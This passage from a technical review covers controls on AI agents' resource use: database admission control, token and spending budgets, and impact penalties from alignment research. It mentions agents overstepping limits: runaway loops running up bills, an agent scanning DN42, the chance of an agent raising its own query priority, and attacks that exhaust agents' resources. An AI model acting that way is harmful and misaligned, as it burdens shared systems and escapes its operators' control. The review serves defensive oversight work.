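If the estimates are right, the queries admitted to a bucket of size B with drain rate r can consume at most B + rT in any period of T seconds. For the agent, the limit is 40 CPU-seconds in a minute, compared with the 240 it tried to use. If the agent stops sending queries, a full bucket empties in 20 seconds. The bucket's size determines the largest burst the operator allows, and the drain rate determines the agent's long-term share of the server.

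An operator can give each agent its own bucket, but ten agents with this allowance could still use five processors continuously. A query that matches several budgets must satisfy all of them, so the operator could also place the ten agents in a shared budget with a drain rate of two. This limits the combined load from many agents that each send a harmless number of requests, at least on one database.

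None of the three checks measures how busy the rest of the server is, so a budget small enough to protect the checkout at midday will also refuse harmless queries at night. Changes to the limits generally take effect within a second or two, so an operator could relax them overnight or tighten them during an incident. Reynolds notes that these changes work even when the server has no free connections, because the new limits arrive in a configuration file.

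A budget can also run in a warning mode, which lets queries proceed but records the ones it would have refused. PlanetScale recommends starting this way. For an agent, this would let the operator find examples of false refusals before they cause trouble. Once enforcement is on, a refused query returns an error that identifies the limit it exceeded, and the agent's software must decide whether to wait, rewrite the query or give up. According to PlanetScale's *FAQ and troubleshooting*, operators may still need timeouts and limits within the application, for example to protect other services.

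### Queues and extra machines

Amazon Redshift's workload manager, Auto-WLM, normally runs a heavy query where there is room or makes it wait, instead of refusing it. It predicts each query's running time and memory use with the model that Saxena and colleagues trained on each customer's past queries. If the predicted time is short, the query can run in a small part of the machine reserved for short queries. Otherwise, the manager checks for room on the customer's main cluster of machines, then on any temporary clusters. If there is no room, the query waits.

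If Auto-WLM predicts that a query will be short but it runs too long in the reserved part, the manager cancels it and reruns it as a long one, without the user noticing. A wrong prediction therefore wastes some work but doesn't cause a failure. On a 100-gigabyte benchmark, the reserved capacity reduced the time at the 40th percentile by over 90%, but the slowest query took 20% longer. Saxena and colleagues observe that whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the customer's workload.

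The manager uses Little's law, a result from queueing theory, to decide how many queries to run at once on a busy cluster. In a stable system, the average number of running queries equals the number finished per second times their average running time. Suppose ten queries are running and take 20 seconds each on average, so throughput is 0.5 queries a second. The manager assumes that adding an eleventh will make all eleven take a tenth longer. If the new query would otherwise take two seconds, the average becomes 20.2 seconds and throughput rises to about 0.54, so the manager admits it. If it would otherwise take 60 seconds, the average becomes 26 seconds and throughput falls to about 0.42, so the manager makes it wait.

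Once queries have waited for more than 60 seconds, the manager can start a temporary cluster, which it releases after four idle minutes. This protects other users from contention, but the customer pays for the extra machines. If an agent keeps sending queries, redirecting them could leave the customer with a large bill instead of a slow database. Customers can limit the number of extra clusters, and queries wait once that limit is reached.

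CockroachDB, another database, queues work without predicting how much each query will use. Cockroach Labs' *Admission Control* describes queues for processor time and disk writes, ordered mainly by priority. A user can mark a session as critical, regular or background. If the shop's agent used a background session, the checkout's operations would run before the agent's whenever the processor was overloaded, and at night the agent's join could run at full speed. The operator would only need to know that customers matter more than the report, which is much easier to judge than how long a join will take.

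Under sustained load, a low-priority query may wait until it times out, perhaps after it has partly run, and Cockroach Labs acknowledges that the database can't refuse requests early when the queues are long. Admission control doesn't directly control memory use either. Because priority is a session setting, an operator should make sure that an agent writing its own SQL can't raise its own priority to critical.

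### Refusing early to protect response times

For some services, refusing a request immediately is better than answering it late. An overloaded web database may spend much of its time on requests whose users have already given up. *Avoiding Bad Query Mixes to Minimize Unsuccessful Client Requests Under Heavy Loads* (Tozer, 2009) describes Q-Cop, a prototype that refuses requests it predicts won't finish in time.

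Q-Cop predicts a query's running time from its type and from how many queries of each type are already running. In Tozer's experiments, response times could vary by more than 50% depending on the mix of other queries as well as their number. Processor utilization, which many operators would use to measure load, correlated only weakly with response times. Across the workloads tested, Q-Cop left an average of 47% fewer requests unserved than the next best method. The workloads consisted of standard queries for an online shop, and Tozer had measured many combinations of them beforehand. This would be difficult to do for queries that an agent invents.

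Xu and Colmenares (2023), in *Admission Control with Response Time Objectives for Low-latency Online Data Systems*, describe a later system, Bouncer, for the database that stores LinkedIn's network of people and companies. Operators set targets for the median and 90th-percentile response times of each query type. Bouncer estimates how long a new query will wait:

expected wait = total processing time expected for queries in the queue / number of parallel processes

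It separately adds the median and 90th-percentile processing times of recent queries of the same type, and refuses the new query if either total exceeds its target.

In one simulation, the response-time targets were 18 and 50 milliseconds, and 100 processes handled the queries. Slow queries took 20 milliseconds on average, with a median of 12.5. If 30 slow queries are in the queue, they represent about 600 milliseconds of work, which is divided among the 100 processes, so the expected wait is 6 milliseconds. Another slow query would have an expected median response time of 18.5 milliseconds, which is over the 18-millisecond target, so Bouncer refuses it. A fast query, with a median of 0.4 milliseconds, would take only about 6.4 milliseconds, so Bouncer admits it.

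When the simulated load reached one and a half times the server's capacity, Bouncer refused 98% of the slow queries but only 11% of queries overall. Slow queries made up 10% of the requests but about 30% of the work, so refusing them freed a lot of capacity. Xu and Colmenares added a rule that always admits a small share of each query type. With that share set at 10%, Bouncer refused 88% of slow queries and 12% of queries overall. On a test cluster with LinkedIn queries, versions of Bouncer with such safeguards refused about 15 to 30% fewer queries than methods that ignored query type. Each decision took 18 microseconds on average.

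Bouncer is evidence that rules based on query type can work well when each type contains similar queries and someone measures how long they take. LinkedIn's applications send labeled requests for specific operations, such as finding a person's friends. An agent's general SQL tool puts one-row lookups and enormous joins under the same label, so Bouncer's estimate for the next query would be much less informative. An operator using this approach could give the agent narrower tools.

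### SafeLoad

The largest published test of predicting trouble before a query runs comes from AnalyticDB, a data warehouse run by Alibaba. *SafeLoad* (Wu, Li et al., 2025) is designed to identify queries that will run out of memory. These queries use an average of more than half an hour of processor time before they fail. If the system recognizes one in advance, it can redirect the query to a separate cluster with enough memory.

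In the PostgreSQL discussion of admission control, Berkus (2010, *Re: Admission Control*) warned that memory estimates were inaccurate, so a database that relied on them would have to leave some memory unused to be safe. SafeLoad predicts whether a query will fail instead of estimating how much memory it needs. It bases the prediction on the query's plan and measurements of the cluster, such as recent processor and memory use.

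Wu and colleagues collected over 150 million production queries from more than 800 clusters on three consecutive days. There were 4,014 memory overloads on the first day, 2,508 on the second and 2,331 on the third. The researchers trained each method on one day and tested it on the next. On the first test day, only about one query in 20,000 ran out of memory.

They compared the methods mainly by precision and by the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

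F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect method and close to zero if either precision or recall is close to zero. In the table, the figure before each slash is for the first test day and the figure after it is for the second.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using the query's text | 18% / 0.2% | 7% / 0.3% | 0.10 / 0.003 |
| Model using the query's plan | 49% / 52% | 54% / 50% | 0.51 / 0.51 |
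| Simple rule | 0.2% / 0.2% | 95% / 97% | 0.004 / 0.005 |
| Full SafeLoad system | 81% / 81% | 88% / 89% | 0.84 / 0.85 |

On the second test day, the model based on query text found only seven of the 2,331 overloads. The model based on the query plan did much better, probably because the plan reflects the size of the tables, but it still missed about half of the overloads, and about half of its alarms were false. The full system found almost nine in ten overloads, and about one in five of its alarms were false.

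Two other methods predicted how much memory a query would need and compared this with the memory available. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.38. Wu and colleagues explain that a query's demand can spike at any moment, and that the available memory can change after the query arrives but before it needs the memory. Accurate measurements of the cluster may therefore be out of date before the query fails.

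### Why the simple rule was accurate but useless

The simple rule flags a query if all of the following are true:

- The plan has more than one join, or a window function (a calculation over related rows, such as a running total).
- The query reads more than one megabyte from its tables.
- The same cluster had a memory overload the day before.

On the first test day, this rule classified 97.8% of queries correctly and found 2,393 of the 2,508 overloads. But it also flagged about 2.2% of the almost 51 million harmless queries. That made about 1.1 million false alarms, or 464 for every overload it caught, so its precision was 0.2%.

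Accuracy is misleading here because almost all queries are harmless. A program that never flagged anything would miss every overload but still be 99.995% accurate on the same day. The full SafeLoad system raised 512 false alarms, about one for every 100,000 harmless queries. Axelsson calculated that an intrusion detector would need a similar false-alarm rate for most of its alarms to be genuine.

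The rule was still useful as a first step. It cleared 97.8% of queries in less than a microsecond each, and the remaining 2.2% went on to the learned models, which took about half a millisecond. It also raised the share of overloads among the queries that reached the models, from one in 20,000 to about one in 460.

### Where the improvement came from

The plan-based model scored 0.51 and the full system 0.84. Wu and colleagues attribute the plan-based model's misses to its lack of cluster measurements, but the 0.33 gap may not come from those measurements alone, because the full system has several other additions. The researchers tested the effect of removing these one at a time.

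| Component removed | F1, first test day | F1, second test day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Simple rule as a first step | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Separate models for clusters with many overloads | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Correction from earlier misses | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Quotas on alarms | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| All learned models | 0.03 | 0.03 |

No test removed only the cluster measurements, so their contribution is unknown. Every version that kept a learned model also kept these measurements and did better than the plan-based model, which is consistent with the measurements being useful. But each of those versions also kept most of the other components.

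The quotas limit how many queries SafeLoad can redirect from each cluster in a day. A cluster's quota is proportional to the number of overloads it had the day before. An alarm uses one unit of the quota if the model's prediction is certain and up to two if it is uncertain. Each overload that SafeLoad misses reduces the number of units that later alarms use. When the remaining quota is too small for an alarm, SafeLoad lets the query run normally. On the first test day, the quotas raised precision from 55% to 81% and reduced recall from 91% to 88%.

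This works well if each day's workload resembles the last. But suppose a company connects a new agent to a cluster that has had almost no overloads. The quota would be small when the agent began to cause overloads, and the system would raise it only after some queries had failed. SafeLoad might therefore adapt too late to a sudden change, though nobody has tested it on queries from agents.

SafeLoad's method of correcting for missed overloads looks more promising for agents. When SafeLoad fails to predict an overload, it stores a numerical description of the query and the cluster, and flags later queries that match it almost exactly. Wu and colleagues added this method because people often retry a failed query with small changes. The method raised recall from 83% to 88% on the first test day and from 82% to 89% on the second. It could also catch an agent's rewritten query if the query plan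 barely changes.

### The time and money saved

Without SafeLoad, queries that ran out of memory wasted 1,491 CPU-hours on the first test day and 1,187 on the second. Only one query in 20,000 failed, but the waste was roughly 1% of all processor time used, based on an average of 8.6 seconds per query. In replays of the recorded workloads, SafeLoad cut the waste on customers' clusters by 87 to 88%, to 199 and 147 CPU-hours. The redirected queries still used processor time elsewhere, but presumably produced answers.

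The direct financial savings were small. At the prices Wu and colleagues assumed, customers saved $388 on the first test day and $312 on the second, or less than 50 cents a day per cluster. The researchers also counted time on the separate cluster as free up to a limit that the tests didn't reach. The more important benefit is probably that fewer business processes fail partway through, which they mention but don't measure.

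### Failed queries and harm to others

SafeLoad's scores measure how well it predicts that a query will run out of memory, not how well it predicts harm to other users. SafeLoad labeled a query as an overload if its logs contained an out-of-memory error or a related failure, and checked the labels against records of memory use. A query that completed was a negative example, no matter how much it slowed everything else. The shop's join would therefore count as harmless if it had enough memory, even if it blocked all customer payments for half a minute.

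A query can also fail because of other queries. When memory runs short across a cluster, AnalyticDB may cancel a large query to keep the system stable, even if that query hasn't exceeded its own limit. Suppose an agent sends hundreds of modest queries that fill most of the memory, and the database then cancels an accountant's monthly report. The report gets the label, and the agent's queries count as harmless. Redirecting the report would be sensible, but it wouldn't identify the agent's queries as the cause.

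SafeLoad's 88% recall therefore doesn't measure the share of damaging queries it would catch. To measure that share, researchers could replay a workload with and without one query and add up the changes in the other queries' response times. Doing this for 50 million queries would be impractical, but a sample of the heaviest ones might be enough to show how often a successful query delays others. To measure the harm that many small queries cause together, researchers would have to remove all of an agent's queries from the replay at once.

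## Limits on an agent's total consumption

A budget is a cap on consumption added up over many actions, enforced by software outside the agent. If action i consumes cᵢ and the cap is B, the software allows the agent to continue only while

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

The leaky bucket in Traffic Control applies a similar rule to one database's recent load. A task budget covers everything the agent does for a task, including its calls to language models and outside services.

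A limit on total consumption can catch harm that checks on single actions miss, as in the case of the accounting agent's runaway bill. The agent's 15,000 calls cost about $3.30 each on average, so a limit of $10 per call would probably have stopped few or none of them. A $500 budget for the whole task would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or 36 seconds. The software enforcing the budget would not have needed to detect the loop or predict what any call would do.

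### How often agents lack a working limit

Most agent frameworks offer a cap on the number of steps, but developers sometimes leave it out or put it in the wrong place. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 open-source agent projects for loops that could repeat costly steps, such as model or tool calls, without an effective limit. Their program flagged 74 loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. In one project, a planner asked the model for a new plan whenever it couldn't read the last one, with no limit on the number of attempts. A limit can also fail because it covers only part of a loop. For example, a cap on a sub-agent's turns doesn't stop an outer loop from calling that sub-agent again.

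The 47 projects are only 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the search excluded agents that take different steps each time without making progress. But the loops found in these projects are ones that could run forever, and most may never have done so.

*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested 20 widely used open-source agents and found 36 flaws in 16 of them that let a user exhaust resources such as memory or disk space. The researchers chose popular agents and tried to make them fail, so the results don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. One agent limited the number of turns in a session and the duration of each download, which kept each file to about 300 megabytes, but it never deleted the files. About 330 downloads of that size would fill a 100-gigabyte disk, even if every user were honest. A disk space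 budget therefore has to carry over from one session to the next.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases of overspending, drawn from bug reports in 21 open-source projects. The most expensive cost one user about $2,150. Khan found the cases by searching for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, scanned 3,830 public code repositories of MCP servers and the software that connects to them, looking for limits on prompt size, prompt growth, repeated tool calls and spending. Only 71 repositories had any of these limits, and none had all four. The researchers argue that the application running the agent should enforce such limits, but the scan didn't cover those applications, so the low count is weaker evidence that agents lack limits than it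 first appears.

### Soft and hard limits

With a soft limit, the application tells the agent how much of its budget remains and relies on it to economize. Software outside the agent enforces a hard limit by counting consumption and halting the agent when the budget runs out.

Ye and Tan (2026) use both soft and hard limits in *Agent Contracts*. They cite an earlier experiment in which giving a model a token budget for its reasoning cut token use by 68% and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. But models often exceeded the budget when it was tight, so a soft limit can save money but doesn't guarantee a maximum. With only a hard limit, an agent that doesn't know it has one call left may use it for another search instead of writing its answer.

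### How far an agent can exceed its budget

Software can count searches or tool calls before they happen, so it can enforce a limit on them exactly. Tokens are harder to limit because providers charge for the text a model produces, and nobody knows how long that text will be until the model stops. Ye and Tan point out that a monitor that adds up tokens after each call can therefore block the next call but not shorten the current one. If no call costs more than m, and up to k calls run at once, the final total can approach

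B + km

In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor halted it, an overshoot of 40%. Zhang and colleagues tried to exceed a $0.10 cap with sequences designed to stay below their other limits, and the highest total was $0.105. The overshoot is likely to be largest late in a long task, because the application resends the whole conversation with each call, which makes later calls more expensive.

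The alternative is to reserve money before each call. The software counts the tokens in the request, adds the maximum length it will allow for the reply, and converts this into a highest possible cost q. It lets the call proceed only if

spent + reserved for other calls + q ≤ B

and afterward releases whatever the call didn't use. The total then can't exceed B, provided that q really is an upper limit.

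Khan compared the reservation method with five existing tools on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a budget of two cents. All five tools overspent in each of 30 runs, while the reservation method never did. Three of the tools only counted steps, so they weren't designed to limit spending, and the other two added up the cost after each call. The 30 runs were also nearly identical, because Khan had turned off the model's randomness. The reservation method didn't overspend in a further 160 runs either, and these are better evidence because most of them had randomness on.

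Khan's default estimates averaged 6.2 times the actual cost, although the median was 2.5 times. If a call that will cost $1 requires a reservation of $6, the agent has to stop when it has $5.99 left. Asking the provider to count the tokens gave estimates within about 10% of the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Khan also warns that the method can fail for reasoning models, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the limit on output length may not cover. An operator who uses such a model also needs the provider's controls on reasoning.

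### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Suppose an agent has a budget of 100,000 tokens and delegates its task to three sub-agents, each with a limit of 40,000. Each uses 35,000. None has exceeded its own limit, but together they have used 105,000. The mistake was in the allocation, since the three limits add up to 120,000.

Agent Contracts prevents this by requiring that the sub-agents' budgets never add up to more than the parent's. A contract sets out an agent's inputs, expected output, permitted tools, criteria for success and time limit. It can also set separate budgets for tokens, calls to outside services, rounds of work, web searches, computing time and money, and the agent must stop when any one of them runs out. The parent typically keeps 10 to 15% in reserve. It can divide the rest equally, in response to requests, or in proportion to the expected difficulty w of each part:

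budget of sub-agent j = (wⱼ / sum of all w) × (B − reserve)

Suppose a parent agent keeps 10,000 of its 100,000 tokens in reserve and divides the rest among a researcher, an analyst and a writer, with weights of 4, 3 and 2. Their budgets are then 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 tokens. If the researcher needs only 25,000, the unused 15,000 go back into the reserve for the analyst and writer to use.

But the researcher might overshoot and use 56,000 tokens, like the agent in Ye and Tan's test. This overshoot of 16,000 would exceed the 10,000-token reserve by 6,000. Unless the parent cut the remaining budgets by that amount, the team could use 106,000 tokens even if the analyst and the writer stayed within their limits. The parent therefore needs a reserve large enough to cover possible overshoots, or software that reserves tokens before each call.

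Sub-agents can also draw on one shared budget, but then the timing of the checks matters. In an experiment by Khan, three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each made a call that used 23. All three checked the budget before any had recorded what it used, so they went ahead and used 69 units in total. This happened in all 30 runs.

The usual remedy is a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve its share. Each call had to reserve 31 of the 60 units, so the lock-based version ran the first sub-agent and refused the other two. If they had waited for the first to release its unused units, one more could have run. Khan also tried dividing the budget into three separate shares of 20, but each was too small for a sub-agent to start. With a budget of 100 units, each share was 33 and all three sub-agents ran. Separate shares are simpler to enforce, but they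 can leave a team unable to do work that its total budget would cover.

### Tests of Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan's largest experiment used 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and could ask for changes. The pair attempted each problem once under a contract that allowed at most 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. Under the contract, the agents also received regular updates on what remained.

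The contract reduced average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. Without it, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, so a few very long runs must account for much of the average. The agents solved 37 of the 70 problems under the contract and 42 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

The experiment changed the token limit, the number of rounds and the agents' instructions together, so the saving can't be attributed to any one of them. The average run under the contract used only 7% of its token limit, so the limit was probably not the main cause.

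In another experiment, a team of three agents researched 50 topics. The sub-agents' budgets never added up to more than the parent's, but this mainly confirms that the software added the budgets correctly. The run that reached 56,000 tokens also came from this experiment.

Ye and Tan also gave a model 50 logic puzzles under different limits on reasoning and time. With no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, it solved 70% of the puzzles and ran out of time on 26%. With moderate reasoning and 90 seconds, it solved 86% and ran out of time on 10%. A tight budget can therefore reduce the number of correct answers even when nothing has gone wrong.

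### Bounded Autonomy

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives each part of a task its own token budget, which the agent can receive only once. Before the agent starts, the application divides the task into subtasks and specifies how to verify that each is complete, for example by checking the airline's own records for a flight booking. Each budget is based on how many tokens similar work used in normal runs. An agent that retries, restarts or changes its plan gets no new budget.

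All model and tool calls go through a gateway, which reserves tokens before each model call. The gateway separately limits the number of tool calls, how long they run and how much data they return, because a tool can use a lot of computing time without using any tokens. If a subtask runs out of tokens or seems stuck, the gateway stops normal work. The agent may then draw on a separate recovery pool, which all subtasks share and nobody can refill.

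The researchers tested this on customer-service tasks with two models. The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks, a step limit and a deadline, but no token budget. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-Flash under normal conditions and under the strongest version of each of three attacks.

| Condition | Average tokens without budgets | Average tokens with budgets | Change in success rate |
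|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Padding that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Repeated timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

The budgets had almost no effect on normal work and greatly reduced the resources used by oversized results. They saved few resources when tools repeatedly timed out, and under heavy padding they stopped the agent from finishing some tasks. Chen and colleagues didn't test using just one cap for the whole task, so it is unclear how much the more elaborate design adds.

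The design also requires someone to define the subtasks in advance and find a reliable way to verify each one. This is feasible for changing a flight, but it would be much harder for the question the shop's agent was asked, because no record states why sales fell.

### Checking memory before a tool runs

A program releases its memory when it finishes, so a memory budget limits the amount in use at any moment instead of a running total. If a program exceeds its limit, the operating system usually kills it and its work is lost. *SkillEffect* (Wang and Shi, 2026) therefore checks a program's memory use before the program runs, and can replace the program with a version that needs less.

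The process has four steps:

1. The software reads the program that the model has written and tries to match it to one of six kinds of computation it knows.
2. If it finds a match, it examines the input file, prepares a version that works through the data in small pieces, and calculates an upper limit on memory use.
3. If enough memory is free, it reserves that amount and runs the new version.
4. It checks the result before releasing it.

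If there is no match, or too little memory, the software refuses the program before it starts.

In one example, a program loaded 750,000 log entries, sorted them by risk and returned the top 64. This used 772 MiB of memory (a MiB is about a million bytes). A replacement program read the entries one at a time and kept only the 64 riskiest so far, which used 16 MiB and gave the same answer. With a limit of 128 MiB, a common limit for the isolated environments in which agents run code, the original failed in all three runs and the replacement succeeded in all three.

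Wang and Shi also ran 24 tasks under six memory limits, using both the memory-heavy programs and low-memory versions.

| Memory limit (MiB) | Tasks completed, memory-heavy | Tasks completed, low-memory |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 12 |
| 128 | 0 | 24 |
| 256 | 4 | 24 |
| 512 | 20 | 24 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 24 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 24 |

These runs show how much rewriting can help, but they didn't go through the full checking process. In a separate test, the complete system ran five kinds of computation three times each under a 128 MiB limit. All 15 runs gave correct answers and stayed below the calculated maximum.

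The memory estimates are reliable because the system handles only a few kinds of program, and engineers must write and audit code for each new kind. Checking took less than half a second for most inputs, but about 42 seconds for a large spreadsheet, which was as long as the computation itself. The system covers only local tools that read data.

### Useful work and waste

A budget can stop valuable work as well as waste. Zhang and colleagues found that a cap of five consecutive tool steps interrupted all 60 of their legitimate workflows, which took 8 to 12 steps each. Luo and colleagues warn that a strict download limit could prevent an agent from collecting all the papers it needs for a literature review.

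A generous cap on an agent's total consumption can stop endless loops while halting few ordinary tasks. Suppose an agent performs 1,001 tasks and gets stuck in an endless loop on one of them. If 5% of the ordinary tasks exceed the cap, it halts 50 of them along with the loop, for a precision of 2%. If the operator raises the cap so that only one ordinary task exceeds it, precision rises to 50%. Recall stays at 100%, because an endless loop eventually reaches any cap. The operator loses more money on the loop, but knows the maximum loss in advance. Raising a ceiling on the cost of single queries, by contrast, lowers recall because more harmful queries get through.

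Another option is to release money as the agent makes progress. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 24 workflows with the model Mistral Small 4. With a fixed cap of $0.10, the agent completed 13 workflows, and the cap interrupted nine. In a second version, the cap could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16 once the application verified that the agent had reached certain milestones. The agent then completed 22 workflows without interruption. The average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113, but the cost per completed workflow fell from about $0.18 to $0.12. The researchers didn't test a fixed cap of $0.16, which might have done as well on these legitimate tasks. Requiring progress would matter more for a stuck agent, because it would never receive the additional money.

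An application can also show the agent how many resources a step will use so that it can choose a less demanding one, as Liu and colleagues propose for databases. When Wang and Shi gave an agent no information about resources, it chose the memory-heavy method in all 16 valid tool calls. In a separate test with other models, adding a memory instruction to every prompt produced correct low-memory programs for nine of 24 tasks, compared with four when the model was told about the memory limit only on a retry. These models were small and often couldn't write a correct program of any kind, so more capable models would probably benefit more. Still, the results give an operator little reason to rely on resource information without a hard limit.

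### Stopping halfway

Halting an agent can also cause damage. Suppose the shop overcharges 500 customers and asks an agent to refund them, but the agent reaches its budget after 300 refunds. The other 200 customers are still waiting, and a new agent that starts from the beginning could refund the first 300 again.

If all the changes are in one database, the agent can make them in a single transaction, which the database undoes if the agent stops early. But a long transaction may lock records that customers need. For files, SkillEffect keeps the output private until it is complete. Wang and Shi deliberately crashed the system 45 times before the output was complete, and it never released a partial result. Neither method can recall an email or a payment, and Wang and Shi exclude such actions from their system.

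When an agent acts in outside systems, Bounded Autonomy checks what happened before letting it resume. It keeps the operations that succeeded and allows another attempt at those that didn't take effect. If it can't determine whether an operation succeeded, it doesn't repeat that operation. In the shop's case, this would mean checking the payment records before issuing more refunds.

Chen and colleagues ran the same attacks on an agent with and without recovery. Recovery raised the share of tasks completed from 21% to 58% under padding, from 23% to 64% with oversized results, and from 31% to 55% with repeated timeouts. Halting an agent that has no means of recovery therefore leaves many more tasks unfinished, at least under attack. The researchers didn't report how many halts left records inconsistent.

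An operator can also reduce the risk by choosing carefully when to halt. For example, the software could stop approving new refunds when 10% of the budget remains, finish the current one, and use the remaining budget to record which customers have received their money.

### Other people's servers

A budget in tokens or dollars does little to protect the machines an agent uses. The shop's join might take a hundred tokens to write and return a few rows, so it would use little of a token budget while overloading the database for 30 seconds. Such a budget can also fail to protect outside services. Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 unbounded loops and judged that 65 could run up large bills for model calls and five could use up an outside tool's allowance of requests.

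Operators can also limit the number and duration of tool calls, as both Agent Contracts and Bounded Autonomy do. A limit on the number of calls is crude, since six small lookups count the same as six enormous joins. Limits on running time are better, but even a short query can badly slow a server that is already busy. When an agent tried to scan DN42, a cap on network traffic would have helped the other members more than any cap on tokens.

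Even well-chosen budgets don't protect a server that many organizations share. If a hundred operators each allow their agents one request a second, together they use all the capacity of the server in the queueing example, although every agent is within its budget. A parent agent can prevent this among its own sub-agents because it controls their total, but separate operators have no common parent, so the server's owner has to set the limit.

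## Impact measures: how alignment research defines a side effect

Alignment researchers have tried to limit how much an agent changes its environment, whereas a budget limits what the agent uses up. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

### Penalizing changes that nobody listed

The example of a robot that knocks over a vase comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The robot earns reward only for moving a box. A designer who foresees the broken vase can add a penalty for it, but the robot might also do something the designer didn't foresee, such as shorting out a socket or damaging a wall. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing "change to the environment" in general, or giving the agent a limited impact budget. They expect side effects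 to be bad on average, since people have often arranged their surroundings the way they like them.

Turning "change" into a number is the hard part. The simplest method measures how far the world's current state is from its starting state. An agent penalized for this distance would also resist changes that people or nature would make. A designer could instead compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had stayed passive, but "passive" has no obvious meaning for a robot holding a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

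Measuring an agent's control over its surroundings doesn't solve the problem either. Amodei and colleagues discuss empowerment, the amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about the future. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds just one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider a much more powerful AI with a goal such as making paperclips. They give it the objective

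U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. They cap u but not R, so that success at the task can't compensate for an unlimited impact. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To make this a real possibility, they imagine that the switching signal passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. If X means that the signal arrives, then

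R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not X)|

where V_w is a list of the values of millions or billions of variables in a possible world w. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. None of these matters much to the designer, but an AI could hardly take over the world without changing the odds for some of them. If switching the AI on raises the probability of one combination of values from 2% to 5%, and changes no other by more, R is 0.03.

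Using probabilities keeps unpredictable accidents from counting as impact. In one example, an AI serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter, who then decides a very close election partly because of them. The consequences are large, but R stays low because nobody could have foreseen them. Armstrong and Levinstein also have to leave out variables too closely tied to whether the AI is on, such as its electricity consumption.

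This proposal is theoretical, and nobody could calculate R for the real world. Later researchers worked with environments small enough for a computer to calculate what the agent's actions make possible or impossible. The general problem remains open, and *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) still describes a formal definition of low impact as elusive.

### A room with one vase

The later measures are easiest to compare using an example with four states. A robot is on the left or right side of a room, and a vase in the middle is intact or broken. The robot starts on the left with the vase intact. It can stay put, walk straight across and break the vase, or walk around the vase. Each crossing takes one step, and a broken vase stays broken. The robot's task is to reach the right side, which ends the run. It earns a reward of 10 for walking straight across and 9 for walking around, which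 uses more energy.

The reachability of one state from another is γⁿ, where n is the smallest number of steps between them and γ is a discount for delay, here 0.9. A state that the robot can never reach has a reachability of zero. (If outcomes are random, reachability is the expected value of γⁿ under the best strategy.)

| Current state | Reach left, intact | Reach right, intact | Reach left, broken | Reach right, broken |
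|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, intact (stayed put) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Right, intact (walked around) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Right, broken (walked straight) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

### Relative reachability

Earlier methods penalized an agent according to how hard it was to get back to the baseline state. In the example, this penalty is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for walking around and 1 − 0 = 1 for breaking the vase. The penalty correctly separates these two actions, but any irreversible action receives the maximum of 1, whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred. It also fails when the task itself is irreversible. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which already incurs the maximum penalty, so setting fire to the kitchen as well would not increase it.

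Relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, introduced, averages the losses over all states. If s is the current state, b is the baseline and N is the number of possible states y, the penalty is

d(s, b) = (1/N) × sum over y of max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

In the example, b is the state in which the robot did not move. Walking around the vase reduces the reachability of "left, intact" by 0.1 and of "right, broken" by 0.09, so the penalty is 0.19/4 = 0.0475. Breaking the vase reduces the reachability of the two intact states by 1 and 0.9, so the penalty is 1.9/4 = 0.475, ten times as high. Breaking more vases would make more states unreachable and raise the penalty.

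The agent receives its task reward minus β times the penalty, so walking straight is worth 10 − 0.475β and walking around is worth 9 − 0.0475β. The robot breaks the vase if β is below about 2.3 and doesn't cross at all if β is above about 189. The range of β in which it walks around the vase is wide in this room, but a designer who doesn't know what the side effects will be can't calculate that range directly.

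### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task and penalize any action that changes how well it could pursue them. If s is the current state and a is an action, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

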